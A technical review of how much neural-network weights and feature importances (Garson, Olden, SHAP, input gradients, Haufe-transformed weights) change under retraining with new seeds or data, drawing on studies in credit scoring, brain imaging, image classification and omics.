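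Kolen and Pollack (1990), in *Backpropagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, mapped how a network's final weights depend on its starting weights. Their network had two inputs, two hidden units and nine weights, counting the constant terms, and learned the logical "or". They varied two of the starting weights from −20 to 20 in steps of 0.2, in 40,000 runs, and sorted the trained networks by the signs of their weights. Of the 512 possible sign patterns, 37 occurred, counting runs that had not finished learning. When they zoomed in on the borders between patterns, they kept finding finer structure, down to steps of 0.000016, so two almost identical starting points could lead to quite different weights.

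Some of these patterns are duplicates, since swapping the two hidden units can change the signs without changing the function, but swapping can account for at most half of them. The starting weights were also far larger than the range of 0.5 or less that Kolen and Pollack recommend for reliable training, so the map probably exaggerates how erratic an ordinary run is. Kolen and Pollack concluded that the sensitivity is irrelevant to an engineer, who can copy a good set of weights, but that scientific claims based on a trained network require a record of its starting weights.

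### Directions in which the loss barely changes

Most of the freedom in a network's weights is approximate. Near a minimum $w^*$, a small change $\delta$ in the weights raises the loss by about

$$L(w^*+\delta) - L(w^*) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta = \tfrac12\sum_j \lambda_j\,\delta_j^2,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, $\lambda_j$ is the curvature along its $j$th principal direction, and $\delta_j$ is how far the weights move in that direction. A direction usually involves many weights at once. If one direction has a curvature of 1 and another has a curvature of one millionth, the weights can move 1,000 times as far along the second for the same rise in loss. Along the rescaling of a ReLU unit the curvature is exactly zero.

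For linear models, Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, derived a similar formula for new data. If the true relationship is linear, the expected squared prediction error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\epsilon) + E\bigl[\Delta w^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X)\,\Delta w\bigr],$$

where $\epsilon$ is noise that no model could predict, $\Delta w$ is the error in the fitted weights, and $\mathrm{Cov}(X)$ is the covariance matrix of the features. An error in the weights therefore matters only as far as the features vary in that direction. Where their variance is 4, a weight error of 1 adds 4 to the prediction error. Where it is 0.01, as it can be when two features nearly duplicate each other, the same weight error adds only 0.01. Accurate predictions do not rule out large errors in weights of the second kind.

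Physicists call a model "sloppy" if its curvatures span many powers of ten. In 2007, Gutenkunst and colleagues examined 17 published models of processes inside cells and found them all sloppy. Fitting such a model to data can leave each reaction rate poorly determined but the model's predictions quite precise, because the predictions depend mostly on a few combinations of rates that the data determine well. They advised modellers to focus on predictions rather than the values of single parameters. There is even less reason to interpret a single network weight, because it lacks the physical meaning that parameters have in these models, which were built from known biochemistry.

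Flatness depends on the data used to compute the loss. If a feature hardly varied among past loan applicants, its weights could be almost anything without affecting the fit, but those weights would affect predictions for a new group of applicants in which the feature did vary.

Curvature cannot measure importance either. Adding 0.1 to the outgoing weight of unit A changes the example applicant's output by 0.15 in the original network and by 1.5 in the rescaled one. This tenfold difference makes the curvature of a squared-error loss with respect to that weight 100 times as large in the rescaled network, although the two networks compute the same function.

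### Garson's and Olden's scores

The two best-known ways to turn weights into feature importances combine the weights along every path from an input to the output. Both are for networks with one hidden layer. Below, $w_{ki}$ is the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $k$, and $v_k$ is the weight from that unit to the output.

Garson's algorithm, from 1991, first divides each hidden unit among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of its incoming weights. It then averages these shares over the units, giving more influence to units with large outgoing weights:

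$$G_i = \frac{\sum_k |v_k|\,s_{ki}}{\sum_k |v_k|}, \qquad s_{ki} = \frac{|w_{ki}|}{\sum_j |w_{kj}|}.$$

*Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, which models the processing of plant material, uses this version. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* gives a different formula under the same name. That formula multiplies by the outgoing weight before computing the shares, so the outgoing weight cancels and all hidden units count equally.

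Olden's connection weights, which Olden and Jackson introduced in 2002, are sums of products with their signs kept:

$$R_i = \sum_k w_{ki}\,v_k.$$

In the loan network, income scores $2 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 7$ and debt scores $-1 \times 3 + 4 \times 1 = 1$. The table gives all three scores for income and debt, before and after changes that leave every prediction the same.

| Change to the network | Garson, with outgoing weights | Garson, without them | Olden |
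|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% and 45% | 43% and 57% | 7 and 1 |
| Swap units A and B | 55% and 45% | 43% and 57% | 7 and 1 |
| Multiply A's incoming weights by 10, divide its outgoing weight by 10 | 31% and 69% | 43% and 57% | 7 and 1 |
| Replace A by two copies with half the outgoing weight each | 55% and 45% | 51% and 49% | 7 and 1 |

Reordering the hidden units changes none of the three scores, because each is a sum over those units. But rescaling a single unit reverses the order of income and debt in the first version of Garson's algorithm, and duplicating a unit reverses it in the second. The two versions give different results even for the original network, so a paper that reports "Garson importances" for a ReLU network needs to give the formula.

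Olden's score passes all these tests, but it can differ between networks that make the same predictions. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$ for every input, and its score is 2. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+5) - 5$ also equals $x$ for every input above −5, but its score is 1. The score can even be 0 for a feature that fully determines the output. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes the absolute value of $x$, but its two paths cancel in the score. Olden's score is exact if the hidden units are linear, because the sums of products are then the coefficients of a linear model, as *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* points out. With ReLU units, it gives the slope of the output in the region where all the units are active, which may contain few or none of the actual cases. The score also depends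 on the feature's units. Recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would multiply its score by 1,000, so the features need a common scale before their scores are compared.

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, compared Olden's score with other methods on simulated data, where the correct ranking was known. The rankings from Olden's score had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's algorithm, then the most common choice in ecology, scored lowest. But a method can be right on average over many networks while its results for individual networks vary widely.

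de Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, measured that variation. They used a survey of 858 bus passengers in Granada, who rated twelve aspects of the service, such as frequency, speed and cleanliness, and its overall quality. The networks predicted the overall rating from the other twelve. After trying 1 to 30 hidden units with 50 random starts each, 1,500 networks in all, they kept the size with the lowest average error, which was six units. The 50 networks of this size differed only in their starting weights. Most of the networks in the study had an average error below 5%.

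Depending on the starting weights, Olden's score for an aspect of the service could fall almost anywhere between 0% and 100% importance. An analyst with only one network could have reported nearly any of the twelve aspects as decisive or irrelevant. Reordering the hidden units cannot explain this, because it does not affect Olden's score. Nor can rescaling, because the hidden units were sigmoids (smooth S-shaped functions) rather than ReLUs. The weights must have differed by more than reordering and rescaling.

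Only some of the methods that read importance from the outputs gave more consistent results. One method moved each input across its range and recorded how much the prediction changed. In all 50 networks, it gave frequency an importance above 70% and cleanliness an importance below 50%. Another, which added noise to each input, put frequency above 55% and cleanliness below 20%. A third, based on the slopes of the output, varied even more than Olden's score. Slopes depend only on the function a network computes, but networks that fit the same survey equally well can have quite different slopes. All four methods ranked frequency, speed and information highest only when de Oña and Garrido averaged over the 50 networks.

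Few modern networks are simple enough for these scores. The function for Garson's algorithm in the R package NeuralNetTools accepts only networks with one hidden layer and one output. Multiplying the weight matrices together extends Olden's formula to deeper networks, but then even more paths can cancel or be inactive.

### Matching hidden units across networks

Comparing weights between two networks requires knowing which units correspond. One way to find out is to run both networks on the same inputs, record each hidden unit's output, and correlate every unit in one network with every unit in the other. An assignment algorithm then pairs the units to maximize the total correlation. Multiplying a unit's output by a positive number does not change its correlations, so the pairing also works for rescaled ReLU units. Rescaling every unit's incoming weights to the same length, and its outgoing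 weight to compensate, then makes the weights comparable.

Li and colleagues matched units in this way in 2015, using image classifiers that had started from different random weights. Some units had a close counterpart in the other network, but others had none. Sometimes a small group of units in one network carried much the same information as a group in the other but divided it up differently, so the units could not be paired one to one. Splitting unit A into two copies in the loan network is a simple example, because one of the copies would have no partner.

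In some networks, much of the difference in weights comes from the order of the units. In 2022, Ainsworth and colleagues trained two image classifiers separately, then reordered the units of one to match the other. After reordering, they could mix the two sets of weights in any proportion with almost no rise in loss, whereas mixing them without reordering ruined the predictions. The method worked best in networks with very wide layers. The result shows that, after reordering, the two solutions lie in one connected low-loss region, though that region can still contain quite different weights.

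In 2020, Mehrer and colleagues avoided the matching problem by comparing whole layers rather than single units. For each layer, they measured the distance between its responses to each pair of images, then correlated these distances between networks. Reordering the units doesn't change the distances. Networks that differed only in their starting weights agreed closely in the first layer and less and less in later ones, even though they classified images about equally well. Mehrer and colleagues advised neuroscientists who compare such networks with brain recordings to use several networks rather than one. The finding is only indirect evidence about feature importances, because two networks can represent images differently in their middle layers and still respond the same way to changes in the input.

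### Weights of linear models in brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers have used repeated samples of people to test whether weights are also unstable in models that have no hidden units and a single best set of weights. In *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, Tian and Zalesky (2021) used 70,500 features, each the correlation between the activity of two brain regions during about an hour of scanning. They drew 400 unrelated people from a pool of 958 healthy young adults, split them into two groups of 200 and fitted the same type of linear model to each group. They repeated this 100 times and used an intraclass correlation, which in their set-up equals the ordinary correlation, to measure how well the two sets of weights agreed. A value of 1 means identical weights up to scale, and 0 means no relation.

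Fitting the models 20 times to the same people gave agreement above 0.99 for two of the methods, ridge regression (which penalises squared weights) and the lasso (which sets most weights to zero), so randomness in fitting them was negligible. When they were fitted to different people, the weights for predicting fluid intelligence agreed at only 0.11 for ridge regression and 0.01 for the lasso.

With 200 people and 70,500 connections, the weights can change in at least 70,300 independent directions without affecting the prediction for anyone in the group. The ridge penalty selects one solution from this set, which makes the optimum unique. That solution depends on which 200 people are in the group, so a different 200 lead to a different unique optimum.

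Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5,260 children, about 2,630 in each half. They used 87,571 connections to predict 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health. The table compares the two studies. Accuracy is the correlation between predicted and actual scores, and the last two columns give the agreement between halves.

| Study and outcome | People per half | Model | Accuracy | Raw weights | Haufe-transformed |
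|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Zalesky, overall cognition | 200 | Lasso | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| | 200 | Ridge | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| | 200 | Kernel ridge | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Tian and Zalesky, sex | 200 | Ridge | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Chen and colleagues, average of 16 cognitive measures | about 2,630 | Lasso | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| | about 2,630 | Ridge | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| | about 2,630 | Kernel ridge | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.75 |

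Even with thousands of children, the raw weights hardly agreed. Comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of sample size, because the children's connections came from at most 20 minutes of resting scans, compared with about an hour for the adults, and the children took different tests. Within each study, larger samples improved agreement, but Tian and Zalesky found only modest gains from doubling the groups to 400 people.

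The predictions in these studies were weak, which limits the comparison with an accurate network. An accuracy of 0.25 means the model accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. The same connections predicted sex much better, and the weights for sex were also more repeatable. Across the 36 measures in Chen and colleagues, accuracy correlated at 0.97 with the agreement of raw kernel ridge weights. Part of the instability thus comes from outcomes that brain connections barely predict. But even for sex, the ridge weights agreed at only 0.34.

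The last column of the table shows the effect of the Haufe transformation, which replaces each feature's weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues explain the reason for it with two imaginary brain connections. One equals intelligence minus the noise from head movement, and the other contains only that noise. Adding the two predicts intelligence perfectly, so both get a weight of 1, although the second has nothing to do with intelligence. The transformation changes the second connection's weight to zero because its covariance with the predictions is zero.

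For a linear model, the transformed weights are $\mathrm{Cov}(X)\,w$, and multiplying by the covariance shrinks the parts of the weights that the data barely determine. In a direction where the features have variance $d$, a squared error in the raw weights is multiplied by $d$ in the prediction error and by $d^2$ in the error of the transformed weights. If $d$ is 0.01, the error has almost no effect on either. Transformed weights are therefore stable for much the same reason as predictions. Chen and colleagues found that transformed weights agreed better between halves of 200 children than raw weights did between halves of 2,630. Transformed weights from different types of model also agreed, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97.

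In small samples, the transformation's effect varies widely between splits. For fluid intelligence, it raised the average agreement of ridge weights in Tian and Zalesky from 0.11 to 0.18, but the standard deviation across splits rose from 0.04 to 0.25. In a typical split, the transformed weights pointed to the temporal cortex in one half of the sample, and to the prefrontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, in the other. Two laboratories with 200 participants each could therefore have reached different conclusions about which brain regions matter for intelligence.

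Using fewer features also made the weights more stable. Tian and Zalesky divided the brain into 15 networks instead of 300, which reduced the connections from 44,850 to 105. The agreement of the raw weights rose from below 0.1 to above 0.3, but accuracy fell by between 9% and 45%, depending on the cognitive measure. Chen and colleagues dispute that stability always reduces accuracy, since the outcomes their models predicted best also had the most repeatable importances. They add that agreement between samples does not make an importance correct. For example, a penalty strong enough to push every weight to zero would produce perfectly repeatable weights that contain no information.

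Transformed weights also measure something different from raw weights. In the imaginary example, the movement signal gets a transformed weight of zero, even though deleting it would make the predictions worse. A neuroscientist with a large enough sample can use transformed weights to find which connections vary with predicted intelligence, but an engineer can't use them to find which inputs the model needs.

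## How far importances move when a network is retrained

Explanation methods that use a network's outputs do not depend on the order or scale of its hidden units. Their results can still change a lot after retraining, and the size of the change differs greatly between datasets. When Black and colleagues changed only the random seed, pairs of networks that predicted people's income shared, on average, about four of their five most important features. Pairs that detected epileptic seizures shared fewer than one on average, although these networks were right about 98% of the time.

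### Changing the seed or one training example

For each of five tabular datasets, Black and colleagues trained 500 networks with different seeds and another 500 with a different training example left out of each. They drew 24 networks at random from each set of 500 and compared all 276 pairs. For every test case, they used input gradients to list each network's five most important features, then recorded the share that the two lists in a pair had in common. As a baseline, they compared a single network's lists for different test cases.

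The networks predicted credit risk (German Credit and Taiwanese Credit), whether a person earns more than $50,000 (Adult), whether a brain-wave recording shows a seizure (Seizure), and which of three dose levels of a blood thinner a patient needs (Warfarin). In the table, "labels differ" is the share of test cases for which the 24 networks did not all give the same label.

| Dataset | Labels differ, new seeds | Top-5 overlap, new seeds | Labels differ, one example removed | Top-5 overlap, one example removed | Top-5 overlap, different cases in one network |
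|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57% | 0.27 | 26% | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Seizure | 6% | 0.12 | 3% | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Warfarin | 10% | 0.67 | 3% | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 8% | 0.76 | 3% | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Adult | 9% | 0.83 | 6% | 0.89 | 0.46 |

On German Credit, two networks' lists for the same applicant shared 1.35 features on average, and one network's lists for two different applicants shared 1.0. Both figures are above the 0.4 expected by chance with 61 features, but they are so close that a list contains little stable information about the individual applicant. For one applicant, the networks disagreed about whether some features counted for or against the same prediction.

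The overlap of 0.83 on Adult is much better, but the lists for two different people from one network already shared more than two of five features. Of the three steadier datasets, Taiwanese Credit has the smallest gain over its baseline, with an overlap of 0.76 compared with 0.55.

Removing one training example changed the lists less than changing the seed did on all five datasets. The two networks in each pair had the same training data, except that each had one record the other lacked. Their lists were nearly identical on Warfarin, Taiwanese Credit and Adult. On German Credit, which has only 1,000 applicants, about half of the list changed. On Seizure, three quarters changed even though the networks trained on nearly 8,000 recordings, so a larger dataset does not guarantee stable importances.

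Black and colleagues encoded the data in a way that probably makes some of these lists look less stable than a reader would judge them. They turned the 20 attributes of German Credit into 61 features by giving each category its own yes-or-no column. If two networks' lists include different categories of housing, the lists count as different, although a loan officer might say that housing matters in both. The features in Seizure are 178 successive readings from a recording, so a shift of emphasis from one reading to the next counts as a complete change, even if it makes no medical difference.

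The study also used only input gradients, so the overlaps in the table may not hold for SHAP or permutation importance. In the Granada bus survey, the slope-based method varied more between networks than methods that made larger changes to the inputs.

### When the predictions change too

On German Credit, the 24 networks all agreed on the label for fewer than half of the applicants. Neither the predictions nor the importances were stable, so this dataset is a poor example of stable predictions with unstable importances.

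As in the image experiments of Apicella and colleagues, an average pair of networks disagrees on fewer cases than the full set does. With two possible labels, a case on which the 24 networks disagree splits between 23 of the 276 pairs (8%), if one network differs from the rest, and 144 pairs (52%), if the networks split 12 to 12. The networks disagreed on 57% of German Credit applicants, so an average pair disagreed on between 5% and 30% of applicants. The same arithmetic gives between 0.5% and 4.5% for Adult, Seizure and Taiwanese Credit, and at most 7% for Warfarin, which has three possible labels.

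These ranges are more comparable to the top-5 overlap, which is also an average over pairs. On Seizure, two networks agreed on at least 96% of labels but on only 12% of their top features. This is the study's clearest case of importances changing while predictions stay stable. On Adult, the networks agreed on at least 95% of labels and 83% of top features.

Black and colleagues averaged the overlap over all test cases, including those that the two networks labelled differently. Feature importances are likely to differ in those cases, which may explain some of the instability on German Credit. A stricter test would count only cases with matching labels. This could hardly change the results on the other datasets, because pairs of networks labelled so few cases differently.

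Accuracy stayed nearly constant and did not reveal these changes. Across networks that were each trained without one example, its standard deviation was 1.2 percentage points on German Credit and at most 0.2 on the other four datasets. A high predicted probability may not indicate stability either. Black and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network's confidence in a prediction did not reliably show whether retrained networks would repeat it.

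### The Bank of England's comparison

In a Bank of England staff paper, *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023) scored predictions and SHAP values in the same way. They used the Taiwanese credit data with a fixed split between training and test customers. Their networks differed in seed, number of passes through the data, learning rate (the size of each training step), hidden layer size and optimiser (the rule that turns slopes into weight changes). They reported a similarity of 73.9 for predictions and 52.8 for SHAP values, on scales from 0 to 100.

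These numbers seem to show by how much importances are less stable than predictions, but the two scales are not comparable. For each pair of networks, Kumar and colleagues computed the average absolute difference $D$ between their predictions, and did the same for their SHAP values. They then converted each difference to

$$100\times\frac{D_{\max}-D}{D_{\max}-D_{\min}},$$

where $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ belong to the most similar and least similar pairs. They did this separately for predictions and for SHAP values, so a score only shows where a pair falls within the range for its own kind of result.

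Suppose predicted probabilities differ by 0.01 in the most similar pair, 0.20 in the least similar and 0.06 in a typical one. The typical pair then scores 74. Suppose SHAP values differ by 0.001, 0.010 and 0.005 in the corresponding pairs. The typical pair then scores 56, although its SHAP values are much closer together than its predictions. One bad network can also change every score. If it raised the largest difference in predictions from 0.20 to 0.60, the typical pair's score would rise from 74 to 92 without any change in that pair. This is a risk when some of the networks are trained with a poor learning rate or too few passes.

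The figures 73.9 and 52.8 are regression intercepts, not simple averages. The regression predicts a pair's similarity from the settings in which the two networks differ, so each intercept is the predicted similarity of two networks with no such differences. But two networks with the same seed and settings should be almost exact copies and score close to 100, so the regression does not describe such pairs well.

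The regression shows the relative effect of the settings more clearly, because it puts all the effects on SHAP similarity on one scale. On the credit data, changing the seed, an arbitrary number, lowered SHAP similarity by 3.9 points, about as much as changing either of two design choices, the learning rate or the hidden layer size (3.7 points each). Changing the seed also had the largest effect on the similarity of predictions, lowering it by 8.3 points.

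Kumar and colleagues then looked at which features ranked highest and lowest in networks with a test accuracy above 78%. The customer's most recent repayment status was the most important feature in 34% of these networks and the least important in another 34%. The customer's sex was the most important feature in about a tenth. This would be alarming in a bank, where a developer could pick whichever network had the most acceptable explanation.

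There are two reasons to doubt that well-trained networks vary this much. First, some of these networks may have learned very little, and there is no reason to expect stable importances from a network like that. About 77.9% of the customers did not default, so a model that ignored every feature and predicted "no default" for everyone would almost have passed the 78% cutoff. Second, Black and colleagues' networks reached 82% accuracy on the same data, and their top-5 overlap across seeds was 0.76, though for input gradients rather than SHAP.

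The other reason is that Kumar and colleagues appear to have averaged SHAP values over customers without removing their signs. In a linear model with weight $w_i$, a customer's SHAP value for feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average in the background data. If the customers resemble the background data, these values average to about zero, however important the feature is. The remainder depends largely on chance differences between the test customers and the background sample, so it can easily change sign. This could explain why one feature so often ranked as both the most and the least important. Averaging absolute values would have avoided the problem.

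For comparison, Kumar and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to the same training customers each time, varying the solver (the algorithm that searches for the best coefficients) and the penalty recommended for it. The coefficients stayed almost the same. Logistic regression normally has a single best solution, which any working solver will find. The result shows that logistic regression has no seed problem, an advantage for a bank that must reproduce its own model, but it does not show what would happen with a different sample of customers. Bensmail's gene panels and the brain-imaging studies suggest that linear models can be very unstable when the sample changes, at least with thousands of features.

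A further experiment used LSTMs and GRUs, two types of network for sequential data, on the daily returns of 75 companies in the FTSE 100, a British share index. The intercepts were between 85 and 89 for predictions and between 52 and 60 for SHAP values, again on separate scales. A new seed lowered SHAP similarity by 6.4 to 8.0 points, about twice as much as a new learning rate did. A new learning rate lowered the similarity of predictions by 12.5 to 29.3 points, while a new seed had a small effect on them that was statistically significant in only one of four cases.

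The paper concludes that someone who retrains such a network with a new seed could therefore see nearly the same forecasts but different SHAP values. But daily returns are very hard to forecast, and networks that all predict something close to the average return will agree for that reason alone. Another analysis in the paper linked networks whose predictions or SHAP values were strongly correlated. Predictions produced more links than SHAP values on the credit data but fewer on the stock data from before the 2008 financial crisis, so which of the two agreed more across networks depended on the data and the measure.

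### Random splits of many datasets

Gan and colleagues split each dataset at random 100 times, which comes closer to testing whether another sample would give the same list of important features. By comparison, Kumar and colleagues never changed the training data, and Black and colleagues changed only one example at a time. Gan and colleagues covered 13 classification and 13 regression datasets, with between 7 and more than 13,000 features, and about 20 combinations of model and explanation method. Their main results use the average overlap of the ten most important features.

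Gan and colleagues concluded that importances were notably less stable than predictions. They scored the two on different scales, so the size of the difference means little. A comparison of two kinds of linear model is easier to interpret. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty and a linear support vector machine (a classifier fitted to maximize the gap between two classes) gave the same label to 92% of test cases on average, but the average overlap of their top features was only 0.34. These figures measure agreement between two methods on the same data, not the effect of retraining one of them.

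When Gan and colleagues computed feature importances across repeated splits, the methods applied to neural networks were among the least stable on average, along with Shapley values. Random forest importances were the most stable, whether they came from the forest's built-in measure or from permutation. The networks predicted about as accurately as the other models on most of the classification datasets, so poor accuracy cannot explain the whole difference in stability.

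But the networks were trained only briefly, for two passes through the data in classification and ten in regression. The most extreme case is a genetic dataset on the production of riboflavin, a vitamin, with 71 samples and 4,088 features. A 70% split leaves about 50 training samples, or one batch, so ten passes updated the weights only about ten times. The network's accuracy and the stability of its importances were both close to zero. After so few updates, a network's importances must still depend heavily on its random starting weights. The study shows that quickly trained networks have unstable importances, but it probably overstates the problem for networks trained to convergence.

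Among the other models, simpler ones were not consistently more stable. Ridge logistic regression had an average overlap of 0.81 on tumour data with 13,244 features, but only 0.22 on a DNA dataset that also had more features than samples. On that DNA dataset, permutation importance with a random forest scored above 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. A forest is harder to interpret than a single tree or a linear equation, but its list of features was often more repeatable. Gan and colleagues advise testing stability on the dataset at hand, because no method was the most stable on every dataset.

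The raw scores also depend on the number of features. For two random lists, the average overlap down to depth $k$ with $p$ features is expected to be

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{d=1}^{k}\frac{d}{p}=\frac{k+1}{2p}.$$

With $k = 10$ and 13 features, as in the wine dataset, the score expected by chance is 0.42. With 13,244 features it is 0.0004. Most methods scored about 0.9 on the wine data, which is well above chance but much less impressive than 0.81 on the tumour data. Gan and colleagues found importances more stable in regression than in classification, and named four medium-sized regression datasets with high scores. Three of those have 13 features or fewer, which may explain part of the difference.

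Gan and colleagues also asked whether more accurate models have more stable importances. They first compared the accuracy and stability of different methods within each dataset, and found a statistically significant relationship in only four datasets, two for classification and two for regression. One of the four was the riboflavin data, where the barely trained networks had poor accuracy and poor stability. They then compared datasets within each method and found no significant relationship.

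Accuracy and stability may still be related. Each method had at most 13 datasets per task, the datasets differed in many other ways, and only very strong relationships remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In regression, all the network-based methods had more stable importances on datasets where their predictions were more stable, though not significantly so. In the brain-imaging study by Chen and colleagues, where only the outcome changed, accuracy and the stability of the weights rose together. Better accuracy may go with more stable importances within one well-controlled setting, but finding out whether a network's importances are stable still requires retraining it and comparing the lists.

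### Image networks

In images, the features are pixels, and an attribution is a map of the pixels that contributed to the label. Black and colleagues trained networks with different seeds on Fashion-MNIST and on microscope images of colon tissue. They compared the maps using structural similarity, which measures how alike two pictures look and equals 1 for identical pictures. On the tissue images, maps of the same image from different networks had a similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.18 for maps of different images from one network. On Fashion-MNIST, the corresponding figures were 0.25 and 0.50, so by this measure the map depended more on the seed than on the picture. The seed's effect looked smaller when they compared only the top five pixels, which had an overlap of 0.26 across networks and zero between different images.

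Labels were fairly stable in both cases. In one of the paper's tables, at least two networks disagreed on 6% of Fashion-MNIST images and 4% of tissue images; in another, the figures are 11% and 7%. A likely reason the maps were steadier on tissue is that those networks started from weights already trained on a large collection of photographs, so the seed could affect only a small part of the starting weights. The Fashion-MNIST networks started from scratch.

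In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed retrained networks with a new seed, a new order of the training images or a different dropout rate. They then tested whether a simple classifier could tell which of two networks had produced an importance map. If the classifier is right with probability $M$, they define the consistency of the two networks' explanations as $1-2\,|M-0.5|$, which is 1 when the classifier does no better than a coin toss and 0 when it is always right. They averaged this consistency over pairs of networks.

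| Model | Images | Accuracy | Consistency of SHAP maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with two hidden layers | Handwritten digits | 98.1% | 0.07 |
| Convolutional network | Handwritten digits | 99.0% | 0.07 |
| ResNet18, a deeper network | Handwritten digits | 99.4% | 0.00 |
| Support vector machine | Handwritten digits | 94.1% | 0.94 |
| DenseNet-121, already trained on photographs | Chest X-rays | 75.7% | 0.33 |

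The chest X-ray networks were trained to detect edema, a build-up of fluid, and their accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Their importance maps differed both in the heart and lungs, which a doctor would examine, and in the background. Consistency was 0.33 with SHAP and 0.17 with integrated gradients.

A consistency near zero means that two networks' maps differ systematically, but the differences can be of any size. If one network always gave a certain corner pixel an attribution of 0.001 and another always gave it 0.002, a classifier could separate the two networks perfectly, though no doctor would notice the difference. Watson and colleagues also estimated how far apart the distributions of SHAP values were for four networks trained on digits, and got between 0.73 and 0.82 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. This suggests that the differences were more than trivial,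 although the estimate depends on how one smooths the distributions.

The support vector machine was highly consistent for the same reason as the logistic regressions at the Bank of England. Its training problem has a single best solution, and Watson and colleagues changed only the order of the training images and the seed. They compared predictions only by accuracy, so the study cannot show how much of the change in the maps accompanied a change in the diagnosis.

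Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, trained five networks with different starting weights on handwritten digits and five on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They averaged each network's attributions over many images to get one importance per pixel. For three explanation methods, including input gradients, they reported that the importances from different networks were not correlated. They did not measure whether the networks gave the same labels.

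For photographs, this result is only weak evidence that the networks relied on different things. A dog can appear anywhere in the picture, so no pixel position should matter much more than another. If the true importances are nearly equal, the measured differences between them are mostly noise, and the correlation will be low even for networks that recognise dogs in the same way. The digits sit near the centre of their images, so the lack of correlation there is stronger evidence of a difference between the networks.

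Gyawali and colleagues also found that pixels with low average importance were the least stable. This is partly because they measured instability as the standard deviation across networks divided by the average, so the same absolute variation counts for more when the average is small. They obtained better evidence from simulated data with 500 features, 25 of which affected the outcome. Networks that differed only in their starting weights selected different features, and the selections varied more when the true effects were weak.

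Larger regions may give steadier results than single pixels. Because attribution maps can vary with the seed, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) scores regions of an image instead, then correlates these scores between models trained for different purposes. With two standard image networks, most of these correlations stayed highly stable when the models were retrained with new seeds. However, this shows stability only in the relationship between the models' region scores, and each model's own map could still have changed.

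### Networks for biological measurements

Biologists often have thousands of measurements for a small number of samples, and use the importances to choose molecules for further study. In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) found that SHAP rankings changed with the network's design and its random starting weights. Their networks processed the measurements for each type of molecule in a separate small network, then combined the results in a final layer. One dataset contained 60 samples of human lung cells, half of them infected with influenza, with measurements of 4,896 proteins, 491 lipids and 138 metabolites (small molecules involved in the cell's chemistry).

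Claborne and colleagues also added up to 4,000 columns of random noise to the metabolites and trained ten networks at each noise level. They compared the SHAP rankings of the real molecules with those from networks trained without the noise, using a rank correlation that gives more weight to the top places. In networks with hidden layers of 128 units for the proteins, the correlation fell steadily as they added noise, but test performance stayed almost perfect, so checking only the predictions would not have revealed the change. The correlations still generally remained high.

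They tried to prevent the drift by enlarging the layers for the noisy metabolites and shrinking those for the proteins. With 128 units at the start, this made the rankings steadier but the predictions worse. With 512 units, the rankings were steadier when the layers were left unchanged. They therefore had no rule for choosing layer sizes that would make the importances of proteins and metabolites comparable.

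In such data, near-perfect predictions do little to narrow down which proteins a network relies on. The 60 samples came from one type of cell, with five infected and five uninfected samples at each of six time points. If many different sets of proteins separate the two groups perfectly, test performance is no basis for choosing between them. The same networks might have steadier importances in a larger study with more varied samples.

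Importances can also change within a single training run. Gyawali and colleagues trained networks to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using 7,596 protein measurements from 675 people. After every pass through the data, they selected the proteins that scored clearly higher than synthetic copies with no relation to the disease. The loss on held-out data fell smoothly, but the number of selected proteins jumped up and down. Stopping training a few passes earlier could have given a similar loss but a very different number of selected proteins.

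### The results side by side

The studies used different measures, so the rows below are not a ranking. A test case's labels are "unanimous" if all 24 networks gave it the same label. The shipping networks come from Balfaqih and Arief, whose accuracy figures and feature lists came from different random splits of the records.

| Study and data | What changed | Prediction stability | Importance stability | Baseline for the importances |
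|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues, Adult | Seed | Labels unanimous for 91% of cases | Top-5 overlap 0.83 | 0.46 for different people in one network |
| Black and colleagues, Seizure | Seed | Labels unanimous for 94% | Top-5 overlap 0.12 | 0.14 for different recordings in one network |
| Black and colleagues, German Credit | Seed | Labels unanimous for 43% | Top-5 overlap 0.27 | 0.20 for different applicants in one network |
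| Black and colleagues, German Credit | One training example | Labels unanimous for 74% | Top-5 overlap 0.49 | 0.20 for different applicants in one network |
| Balfaqih and Arief, shipping | Training subset | Average accuracy 84.4% | Top-5 Jaccard similarity 0.38 | About 0.06 by chance |
| Kumar and colleagues, credit | Seed and training settings | 73.9 on its own scale | 52.8 on its own scale | None |
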